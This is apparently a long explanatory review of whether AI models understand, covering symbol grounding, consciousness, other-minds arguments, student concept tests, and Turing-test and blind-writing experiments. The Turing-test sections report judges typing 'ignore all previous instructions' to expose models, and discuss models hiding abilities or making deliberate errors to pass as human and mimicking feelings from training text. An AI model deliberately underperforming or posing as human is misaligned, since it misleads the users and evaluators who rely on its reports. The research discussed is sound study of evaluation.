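Searle's answer to the robot reply would also apply to images, which reach the network as numbers and so are "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it. But light also reaches the brain as nerve signals. Mollo and Millière's theory gives a better reason for caution, which is that a network that learns to match pictures with captions may have learned only how two kinds of data go together. On their view, what matters is whether training selected the model's states for representing the world, so images are neither necessary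 nor sufficient.

Harnad has argued that grounding also requires the ability to act on the things that words refer to. *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (Antipov, 2026) reports an example of what can go wrong without this ability, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave in a September 2026 interview with the magazine *Undark*. In its instructions for fixing a dishwasher, ChatGPT tells the owner to press the red button to the left of the door, but there are two red buttons. A person would look at the machine and probably work out which one the instructions meant. Mitchell doubts that writing the instructions shows that ChatGPT could apply them. This is a question about reliable ability, which researchers could test by using a camera to show ChatGPT several dishwashers.

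Bender was the most skeptical of the five. According to Antipov, Bender holds that skill with words doesn't prove a grasp of their meaning, and that readers supply the meaning of ChatGPT's answers from their own knowledge and experience. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that people make sense of a message by drawing on what they believe about its author and asking what the author must have been trying to convey. They do this by reflex, so when they read a chatbot's output they imagine a mind that, in Bender's view, isn't there. Bender still describes chatbots as systems that only manipulate linguistic form.

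This account of reading gives people a good reason to distrust their impression that a chatbot understands them. It doesn't show that the impression is false, because readers would form it whether or not the chatbot understood them. Bender and Koller's case against models relies instead on defining meaning as a relation to communicative intent. On that definition, adding images doesn't settle whether a chatbot means what it writes, because the chatbot would also have to intend to communicate something. In *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, a commentary on the *Undark* interviews, Downes (2026) objects that the experts don't explain how people attach meaning to words. Without such an explanation, it is hard to say what a model would have to do differently.

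### Does understanding have to feel like anything?

Some philosophers think that even a robot that could find coconuts and talk about them intelligently might not understand anything. When people understand a sentence, they usually seem to have an experience of understanding it. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson compared two men listening to the news in French. Jacques speaks French and Jack doesn't. Much the same sounds reach both of them, but their experiences differ greatly. Strawson thought the difference included an experience of meaning, beyond anything the men heard or pictured.

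Skeptics reply that what the two men hear also differs, because Jacques hears separate words where Jack hears a stream of sound. An ambiguous sentence avoids that problem. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. A reader can switch between the two meanings while the words remain the same, and the experience seems to change. Skeptics can still answer that only the reader's mental pictures change. Philosophers haven't settled this, partly because nobody knows how to remove the pictures and see whether anything is left.

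If there is an experience of meaning, it might accompany understanding without being part of it. People can feel that they understand something when they don't. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, and then to explain in writing how the devices work. People tended to lower their ratings after trying. Understanding also seems possible without the feeling, since a sleeping mathematician still understands algebra.

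In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argued that an unconscious state is a mental state only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. He reasoned that thoughts present things in a particular way. For example, a woman who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff. Searle held that no outside description of her brain could settle which she wants, because the difference lies in how the desire would appear to her in consciousness. On this view, the sleeping mathematician still understands algebra because she can wake up and think about it, while a machine that could never be conscious would understand nothing.

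Consciousness is probably not the only thing that could make this difference. The woman would reach for a bottle labelled "water" and ignore one labelled "H₂O", and presumably something in her brain explains why. If so, the two desires differ in how they connect with her other mental states and her actions. A machine's internal states could differ in the same way.

The philosopher Tim Crane has a different argument that minds need consciousness, which Arnold (2026) summarizes in an interview with him, *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*. In this argument, having a mind requires being an organism with a conscious point of view, and a model answering hundreds of thousands of people at once doesn't seem to have a single point of view. But a model can process those conversations separately, so the lack of one point of view across all of them wouldn't show that there is none within each.

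Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. Masley compares them to lifting, which only people and animals used to do, though nobody now minds saying that a forklift lifts a crate. Masley uses Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, and access consciousness, which is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. For example, someone who notices that it is raining can mention it, fetch an umbrella and change her plans. Masley argues that where understanding does need consciousness, it needs access consciousness, and that current AI models can reproduce the relevant parts of it. The essay doesn't claim that they have phenomenal consciousness.

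Ordinary reading gives Masley's view some support. People who read "She rowed to the bank" take "bank" to mean the side of a river, usually without noticing that they have rejected the other meaning. Millière and Buckner report that many philosophers think it too demanding to define reasoning as requiring a thinker to appreciate how premises support a conclusion. Such a definition would exclude much reasoning that may occur unconsciously or in animals.

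People who understand something unconsciously are still conscious at other times. Such cases suggest that a particular act of understanding doesn't have to feel like anything, but they don't show that a system that never felt anything could understand. The forklift analogy doesn't show this either, because the two sides disagree about whether understanding is like lifting in this respect.

No test of a model's output can settle whether it has felt understanding. Even if developers removed people's descriptions of the feeling from the training text, so that the model couldn't copy them, its weights and input would still explain everything it wrote, whether or not it felt anything. Other people's words don't prove that they feel anything either. People assume that others do partly because humans have similar brains and a common ancestry, and a model has neither.

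Researchers can still test for the other kinds of understanding without knowing whether the model feels anything. They can test reliable ability by giving the model unfamiliar problems, and inner organization by intervening on its internal activity. To test grounding, they first have to decide what kind of contact with the world counts. Then they can check what the model learned from, whether it can pick out a coconut, and whether it has internal states that track coconuts and uses them to answer questions about coconuts. If felt experience affects what a system can do, tests of ability could detect the effect, but they couldn't show that experience caused it.

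## How people judge understanding in other people

People credit one another with understanding based on what they say and do, so it can seem unfair to demand more of a machine.

### The polite convention and the other-minds reply

The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Two people could argue about this forever, each convinced that only he thinks. Instead, Turing wrote, it is usual to have "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

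This convention isn't evidence, since people could extend it even to thermostats. But Turing also pointed out that examiners already use conversation to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined an oral examination for a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, rather than a special one like Christmas.

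Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss answers like these as an easy trick if the machine could keep them up. A machine that played a recording of someone reading a sonnet would fail at the first follow-up question. Turing admitted that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve it before testing machines this way. His imitation game also relies on questioning. A judge puts questions to a person and a machine without seeing them.

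One objection to John Searle's Chinese Room, which he called the other minds reply, is that people know that others understand Chinese only from their behavior. A computer could in principle pass the same tests, so anyone who credits people with understanding must credit the computer too. Searle answered that the issue was what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He thought the Chinese Room had shown that a program could produce all the right answers without those mental states. He added that psychologists take it for granted that minds exist and can be known, as physicists do with physical objects.

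Searle was right to separate understanding from the evidence for it. Smoke is good evidence of fire, but a smoke machine makes smoke without fire. His answer still depends on the Chinese Room having shown that a system can give correct responses without understanding, which his critics dispute. It also doesn't explain how to tell which machines understand.

Elsewhere in the same article, Searle wrote that if a robot behaved just like a person, he would find it rational to credit it with a mind as long as he knew nothing else about it. He would change his view if he learned that a formal program accounted for its behavior. He was willing to credit apes and dogs with mental states because he couldn't make sense of their behavior otherwise and because they are made of much the same stuff as people. These reasons resemble the two best-known accounts of how people know about other minds.

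### Analogy and best explanation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* discusses John Stuart Mill's classic statement of the argument from analogy. Mill knew from his own case that having a body came before having feelings, and that feelings caused certain outward signs. Other people had similar bodies and showed similar signs, so he concluded that they had feelings too.

Critics object that this generalizes from a single case. Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* compares it to seeing a box of Kleenex on the front seat of one car and inferring that two hundred similar cars each have one. The philosopher Alec Hyslop thinks one case can be enough if it reveals what causes what. He warns against arguing that similar behavior must have a similar mental cause, because another person's behavior might have a purely physical cause. He reasons instead that if the physical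 states of his own body cause his mental states, then similar physical states in other people should cause similar mental states in them.

The argument from analogy gives little support to the claim that a machine understands. A model's answers may resemble a person's, but a computer chip doesn't much resemble a brain, which leaves only the inference Hyslop warns against. This doesn't show that machines lack understanding. The analogy would be closer for a computer that copied the organization of a human brain.

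The main alternative is inference to the best explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as arguably the most common view among philosophers who work on the problem. Scientists believe in electrons, which nobody can see, because electrons best explain what scientists observe. Similarly, people may believe in other minds because minds best explain how others behave. Robert Pargetter considered rival explanations, such as God working other people like puppets or mental states causing behavior in only one person in the world, and found them implausible.

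This account doesn't require a similar body, so it can cover other species and perhaps machines. Andrew Melnyk objects that behavior alone isn't enough, because people also rely on what they know from their own case. He suggests a complete answer may have to combine several approaches.

Explanations other than understanding are much more plausible for a machine than for a person. Nobody seriously suspects that a colleague has no grasp of her job and answers questions about it by reproducing passages from a vast store of text. But models do memorize passages and exploit shortcuts, so memorization or a shortcut could explain a good answer unless the test rules out both. Inference to the best explanation can therefore lead to different conclusions about different machines, and even about one model's abilities in different subjects. For example, the evidence might favor real ability in arithmetic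 but memorization in medieval history.

Inferring understanding from successful performance works better for some senses of understanding than for others. Reliable ability and inner organization can explain why a model succeeds on new problems, but it is harder to say what felt experience would add to the explanation.

### When people only seem to understand

People often doubt that someone has understood a particular thing, though they rarely doubt that the person has a mind. The usual evidence of understanding can mislead them even when they are judging other humans.

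Physics teachers have closely studied how to tell whether students understand. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test of basic ideas about force and motion, in which the wrong options are beliefs that students commonly hold. For example, many students think that when a truck hits a small car, the truck exerts the greater force, but according to Newton's third law the two forces are equal. Most physics professors at first thought the questions were too trivial to be informative, and were then shocked by how badly their own students did.

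These are average scores, in percent, before and after a physics course:

| Class | Before | After | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona high schools, regular physics | 27 | 48 | 612 |
| Arizona State University, regular physics | 52 | 63 | 139 |
| Harvard University, regular physics | not reported | 77 | 186 |
| Wells's own high-school honors class | 42 | 78 | 30 |

Hestenes and colleagues regard a score of about 80 percent as the threshold for thinking in Newton's terms. They report that students with moderate scores may still do well on conventional tests and get good grades. Many conventional problems require only that a student pick the right equation and put numbers into it. In 1998 Hestenes reported that nearly 80 percent of students could state Newton's third law at the start of an introductory college course, while fewer than 15 percent fully understood it at the end.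 The results for Wells's class suggest that the usual teaching was at fault, since his high-school students ended up scoring about as well as Harvard's.

Hestenes also interviewed 16 first-year graduate students about the questions they had missed. Three of them clearly didn't understand Newton's third law, despite years of physics exams. Swackhamer interviewed high-school students and found that those who had the right concept rarely chose a wrong answer, but that students fairly often chose the right answer for the wrong reasons. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat a score, unless it is high, as an upper limit on what a student understands. They also warn that students can memorize the answers, and that memorized answers mean little without the reasoning that leads to them. The same warning applies to any model whose training text contained the test.

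People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain them. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated themselves on 48 items, including zippers and can openers. They explained four of the items step by step, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's account before giving a final rating. They overrated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts, such as capital cities, or procedures, such as cooking pasta.

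*It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the effect again for devices in three preregistered studies with a total of 607 people. Lower ratings might partly reflect a stricter idea of what counts as an explanation, but people also make objective mistakes. Many people who have seen bicycles all their lives draw the chain around both wheels, which would make it impossible to steer. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI about.

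People can also be wrong about why they did something. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported a study in which 52 passersby examined four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

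In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular word to mind later. The pair "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make students think of the detergent Tide. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the target word doubled from 10 to 20 percent. Students explained their answers with remarks like "My mother uses Tide" and almost never mentioned the pairs, although nearly all could remember them. When the researchers suggested the word pairs as a cause, about a third agreed, but for some words far more students said they had been influenced than probably had been.

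Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so these results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalyzed a related experiment and found that people did have some access to what had influenced them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study doesn't discredit introspection about making a decision, because the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision rather than part of the process of deciding. Even if that is right, a confident answer to "Why did you choose that?" may leave out a cause of the choice.

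The shoppers could still tell stockings from gloves, and the students knew what a detergent was. Someone can do a task well and still explain their own thinking falsely, and the same is true of a model that gives a false account of how it did a sum. Human failures show that good grades and confident explanations are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, though they don't show that models understand. They are a reason to be more careful in judging both people and machines.

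### Reasons to treat machines differently

The most obvious difference between judging people and judging AI systems is that people share our biology. In Undark's interview *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), the philosopher Jonathan Birch says it is entirely reasonable to infer feelings from behavior in animals that evolved as we did and have similar nervous systems. Nobody knows whether conscious experience requires a biological nervous system, which AI lacks.

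Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews don't think silicon alone rules out feeling. They argue in YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Canada, that if a computer had the same functional organization as a brain, the different material wouldn't be a good enough reason to deny it precautions. But language models are organized completely differently. Evers replies in *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, a commentary on their work, that they haven't adequately addressed the change of material or how to justify precautions without evidence of feeling.

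This dispute is about sentience, the capacity to feel, and it matters much less to whether a system can perform a task reliably. A calculator's multiplication can be tested without knowing what the calculator is made of. However, biology does affect how far a test result generalizes. Human abilities tend to come in familiar combinations, so someone who can explain a contract can almost certainly also follow a story or notice that she has repeated herself. A model's abilities may come in other combinations, so its success on one task is a poorer guide to what else it can do.

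Birch and Andrews's second reason is what they call the gaming problem, in which a system that feels nothing uses human-generated training data to mimic behavior likely to persuade people that it feels something. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. In Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, Birch discusses Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA might have feelings. Unlike a crab that guards an injured claw, LaMDA had learned from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings.

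The gaming problem extends to some signs of understanding. "Oh, I see, so it's really a question of timing" is good evidence that a person has just understood something, partly because people who haven't understood seldom know what to say. A model can easily produce such remarks because its training text is full of them, and it can just as easily copy a thoughtful tone or a well-chosen analogy that some teacher has already used. Some abilities are harder to copy, such as reliably multiplying ten-digit numbers, which still takes a procedure. The gaming problem therefore leaves models' reports of their feelings with little value as evidence, seriously weakens the evidence from essays and explanations, and only slightly weakens the evidence from new problems with answers that someone can check.

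A third difference affects examinations, which rely on the limits of human memory. Students can't memorize thousands of past questions and answers, and most find it easier to learn the principles. Examiners can therefore test a sample of the syllabus and infer how well a student understands the rest. A model can recall far more text than any student, so the same inference is riskier for a model.

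### Double standards and fair comparisons

Skeptics can also make the opposite mistake of comparing machines with idealized people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for this in a 2013 article on animal minds, and later applied the idea to AI. It combines defining an ability by its human form with overestimating how well humans perform. Someone who denies that a model understands zippers because its explanation of the mechanism has a gap would have to say the same of most people.

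Masley makes a related charge about language. He agrees that describing AI in human terms is harmful when it suggests abilities AI lacks, but he thinks avoiding such terms is just as misleading when it suggests that AI lacks abilities it has. This seems right, so someone has to find out what abilities AI has before settling on the words.

Unequal test conditions can create an unintended double standard. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, looked at earlier work in which language models did worse than people on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions and a good deal of training, while the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, they did better than the people had.

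The psychologist Chaz Firestone proposed ways to avoid such problems in a 2020 article, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Testers can give a machine limits like a person's, for instance by blurring the edges of an image as human vision does. They can also give people a machine's limits, such as having to choose from a fixed list of labels. Image-recognition systems working from such a list sometimes label a meaningless pattern as a robin, which seems to show that they see nothing like people do. But when Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine had given such a pattern, they usually guessed right. Firestone also recommends giving people and machines different versions of a task where necessary, so that each has a fair chance to show the same ability.

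A fair comparison between language models and people requires at least a human baseline, which means people's scores on the same questions, with comparable instructions and practice. Graders should use the same criteria for both and shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote each answer. If the model can search the web, the people should be able to as well, unless the point is to compare memory.

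The standard for understanding should be the same for people and machines, but the checks should depend on how each could get the right answer without understanding. A tester who gives a model only unpublished questions isn't applying a double standard, because a student who had seen the exam beforehand would also have to take a new one.

### What a top mark in law is evidence of

Suppose a graduate and a model each get a top mark on the same closed-book law examination. In one question, a café owner mops the floor without putting out a warning sign. A customer looking at her phone slips and spills coffee, scalding a child. The candidates have to say who could sue whom and what defenses might apply.

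The graduate has probably learned the principles of negligence and can apply them to stories she hasn't seen before. The results from physics give some reason for doubt, since she may have mastered a routine for this type of question. Examiners can also be fairly confident about many things they didn't test. She would probably notice if a client contradicted himself, and she knows that a case has to exist before she can cite it.

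The model's mark shows that it can produce an excellent answer to this exam paper, which may be all that some users need. It is less certain whether the model applied the principles or adapted a sample answer to a very similar question. Its other abilities need separate tests. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up, a mistake that people who can write like lawyers rarely make.

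Some made-up numbers show how the same mark can be worth different amounts. Let "able" mean able to apply the law reliably to unfamiliar cases. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a candidate is able after a top mark:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a top mark if able ÷ chance of a top mark if not able)

If 30 percent of able students get a top mark and only 1 percent of the others do, a top mark multiplies the odds that a student is able by 30. Even odds become 30 to 1, a probability of about 97 percent. If 90 percent of able models would get a top mark, but so would 45 percent of the others because of what they have memorized, the mark only doubles the odds and raises the probability that a model is able from 50 to 67 percent. The mark is weaker evidence of ability in a model, even though able models do better than able students, because models that aren't able also do much better than students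 who aren't.

A rank among human candidates doesn't solve this problem, and it also depends on who the candidates are. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, the test for new lawyers in the United States. Eric Martínez later pointed out that this figure seemed to come from a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it before. He estimated that GPT-4 would have outscored about 62 percent of first-time candidates overall, and about 42 percent of them on the essays.

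Turing's viva would help more. An examiner could ask what would change if the café had put out a sign but the child was too young to read, or if the customer had spilled the coffee on purpose. The questions should be new, and some should change who is liable, so that repeating the original answer would be wrong. Suppose that, among models with a top mark, 90 percent of the able ones and 10 percent of the others would pass this viva. Passing would then raise the odds that a model is able from 2:1 to 18:1. That is a probability of about 95 percent, still slightly lower than the graduate's based on her written paper alone.

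## Conversation tests in which judges must pick the human

In 1637, René Descartes suggested that people could recognize a machine by its failure to respond sensibly to whatever they said. Alan Turing's imitation game turned a similar idea into a scored experiment.

### The imitation game

The game starts with a man and a woman exchanging typed messages with a judge in another room, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The woman tries to help the judge, and the man tries to mislead. If the judge asks about the length of his hair, the man might describe a woman's haircut. The woman can insist that she is the woman, but this doesn't help much because the man can say the same. Turing then asked whether the judge would choose wrongly as often if a machine took the man's place.

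Most later experiments leave out the man–woman game. A person and a machine both try to convince the judge that they are human, and the machine passes if judges do no better than guessing. Many experiments also limit the conversation to five minutes, a figure taken from Turing's forecast that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, point out that Turing was making a prediction, not setting a pass mark.

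### Five minutes with a person and a machine

The best-known recent experiment is by Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judge had a split screen, with a person on one side and an AI system on the other, and up to five minutes to question both. Participants took turns as judges and as the humans being questioned. Across the 1,023 games, the median conversation had about eight messages, counting both the judge's messages and the replies.

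Some of the models received a persona prompt, which told them to answer like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The others learned only that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. The experiment also included the 1960s program ELIZA. This is how often, in percent, judges picked each system as the human:

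| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

If every judge had guessed, each system would have scored about 50 percent, so a score near 50 could mean that the judges weren't trying. ELIZA's low score makes this unlikely. Guessing also can't explain GPT-4.5's result, since judges picked it as the human more than twice as often as they picked the real person.

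GPT-4.5 was more convincing as a human than the real people were. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare what they read with their own ideas of how people and machines behave, and GPT-4.5 fitted those ideas better than the real people did. The real people weren't told to play a character, and Jones and Bergen suggest they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang.

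The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing any of its weights. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the pass, because every AI system needs some instructions and developers could train the same behavior into a model. That is a good answer if the test is meant to measure how well GPT-4.5 imitates people, but the prompt's effect is a serious problem for treating the score as a measure of understanding, because GPT-4.5 presumably understood as much before it started using slang. GPT-4o's score is even stronger evidence of this problem, because GPT-4o did only about as well as ELIZA, even though it can explain puns and ELIZA does little more than turn people's statements into questions.

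### What the judges went by

Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in half. Only 12 percent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned the style of the writing, followed by how the conversation flowed, and many said they just had a feeling.

Jones and Bergen also found that judges were right most often when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried to override the model's instructions with a message like "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried either, and those who did may simply have been better judges. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, probably because models have plenty of human writing to copy. ELIZA sometimes won because it didn't behave like a modern chatbot. For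 example, one judge didn't think an AI would be "so rude".

One of the more reliable reasons for choosing a witness as the human was that the witness didn't know something an AI would know. To pass, a model may therefore have to hide some of its abilities. Turing expected this. In his sample dialogue, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the answer, given after about thirty seconds, is wrong by a hundred. He thought a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away. But a system that can't add would also get the sum wrong, and the judge couldn't tell which kind of system had answered.

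Jones and Bergen don't think models can pass with simple tricks alone, because a model has to seem more human than about half of the real people it competes with. Their argument would be more convincing if judges had tested more difficult abilities. When both witnesses chat sensibly for eight messages, the judge may well choose between them based on slang and typing errors. Still, the models had to chat sensibly with strangers who could type anything, and ELIZA's score suggests that stock replies would not have been enough.

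In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out that a machine may pass either because its writing is indistinguishable from a person's or because the judges miss the differences. To separate these possibilities, they collected written answers to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings, and kept only the correct ones. Then 1,920 people each read one answer by a person and one by GPT-5 and tried to tell them apart. People did better than chance, but only slightly when they had to pick the human's answer. A simple statistical classifier got about 93 percent right, using features such as punctuation and typing errors. GPT-5 was also much better than people at telling the answers apart.

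The judges in this study still gave weight to length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers from people's but no longer distinguished GPT-5's. Nobody had told GPT-5 to write like a person, and the judges couldn't ask it anything, so an imitation game might turn out differently. But every answer in the study was correct, so the classifier could identify who had written an answer without relying on errors in understanding the story.

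### Spoken conversation

Failing a Turing test can be as hard to interpret as passing one. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that take in speech and reply in speech. They recorded people talking with the systems, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds, and asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was a person or a machine. Listeners called the systems human between 7 and 31 percent of the time. When both speakers were people, listeners called the second one human 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese.

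When other people rated the recordings in detail, the systems came close to humans on logical coherence and on remembering what had been said. They did worse on rhythm, intonation and emotional expression, and their speech lacked "ums" and breaths. A person reading aloud in a flat voice might have some of the same faults. The results give little reason to think that the speech systems understood less than the text models that passed, especially as listeners couldn't question the speech systems.

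### Longer games

Five minutes is a short time for a judge to hold two conversations, so Jones and Bergen ran another experiment in which all 396 games lasted fifteen minutes. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Judges took GPT-5 for the human 59 percent of the time, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. Only LLaMa and ELIZA were tested in both experiments, and LLaMa's score among Prolific participants fell from 65 to 56 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. More time may have helped the judges a little, but they still couldn't reliably tell GPT-5 or LLaMa from a human.

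Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and got the opposite result. Unusually, they also played the man–woman game Turing described, for comparison. Judges chose wrongly in 21 of 37 games between a man and a woman, but in only one of 37 games between a person and GPT-4-Turbo, so GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed by Turing's own standard.

Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature, and suggest that short time limits may explain the reported passes. Their games with GPT-4-Turbo did average about 14 minutes. But longer games weren't significantly more or less likely to end in a correct choice, and the fifteen-minute experiment is also evidence against their explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and its prompt told it to answer in formal language, which may have made it easier to spot. The failure of one older model with one prompt can't show that newer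 models would fail too.

The longest games took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday speech differs a lot from the written language. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Judges sent each question to both a person and the model and compared the answers. Of their final judgments, 47 percent were correct, 44 percent incorrect and 8 percent undecided, so the model passed.

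Judges often relied on misleading clues. About a third of the judgments they made during the conversations were based on language, and these were wrong more often than right. Judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 cases and were right in only two. One judge asked both participants what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. The judge chose one answer because it lacked a comma and used a word like "gonna", and rejected the other, which recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or used what they knew about the limits of language models.

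These games lasted a long time, but judges asked only about five questions on average. Just 33 judges made up their minds, and 17 of them were right, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 35 to 67 percent. A small sample makes it easier for a model to pass if passing means that judges fail to beat chance. Segersven and Henttonen also had the model match the length of the human's answers, which removed a possible clue.

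In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen said of the earlier experiment that models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. ChatGPT 5.2, which wrote the rest of its own prompt, seems to have worked this out. The prompt recommended incomplete sentences and small hesitations, and warned against lists and against understanding everything too quickly.

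### Better judges and harder questions

The evidence is mixed on whether judges who know more about AI are harder to fool. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for people who knew about language models or often used chatbots. In the speech experiment, listeners who reported the most familiarity with AI were right 79 percent of the time, and those who reported the least were right 64 percent of the time, but reporting some familiarity is far from being an expert. One proposal, in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), is to first identify people who are good at telling machines from humans and then use only them as judges. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said that the judges shouldn't be experts on machines.

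Some tests use judges who know the person being imitated. For *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a system to imitate a member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. Twenty rounds are too few to tell whether they could do better than guessing. The game also gave them a topic to discuss, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, to prevent the questions a suspicious friend would ask first, like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?"

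In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue that researchers should make the test harder instead of abandoning it. They suggest longer conversations, experienced judges, human opponents who are experts in their field, and practical tasks such as building a website. If a machine remained indistinguishable from a person under these conditions, they would consider that robust evidence of human-level intelligence.

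Their own experiment provides only weak support. In the easy version, people chatted with a machine for two minutes and then said whether it was human. In the harder version, they questioned a machine and a person side by side for five minutes and earned a bonus for choosing correctly. When the machine was prompted to act human, 44 percent of judges caught it in the easy version and 71 percent in the harder one. But the versions differed in several ways, each had at most 41 judges, and the only model was Llama 3.2 1B, which is tiny by current standards. The experiment shows that test conditions can matter a great deal, but not that a strong model would fail a hard test. The harder version was also no longer than the games GPT-4.5 had won.

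The argument is better than the experiment. Follow-up questions can get past prepared answers, as in Turing's oral examination, and a judge who knows a subject can notice mistakes that others would miss. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. They also think critics who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence it takes to talk like a member of a community. A machine that could talk this way with experts for hours would have shown a great deal of reliable ability, though Ned Block would still want to know how it produced its replies.

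Even when the questions are harder, a model still has to hide its ability to pass as human. It might lose by solving an expert's problem in seconds, or win by pretending to be stuck. Researchers who want to know what a model understands can keep the long interrogation but tell the model to answer as well as it can instead of imitating a person. Experts can then mark its answers alongside people's without knowing which are which.

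## Blind comparisons of AI and human writing

In a blind comparison, readers judge texts by people and AI systems without knowing who wrote which, so they can't mark a text down just because a machine wrote it. Because readers only say which text is better, a model can do well without hiding any of its abilities.

### Imitating fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025; last revised November 2026) is one of the most detailed comparisons. The researchers hired 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programs in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The instructions for each author contained 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had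 no time limit. Three models from 2024 received the same instructions: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees. They saw a person's excerpt beside a model's and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's version of the passage and chose the excerpt that better captured the author's style.

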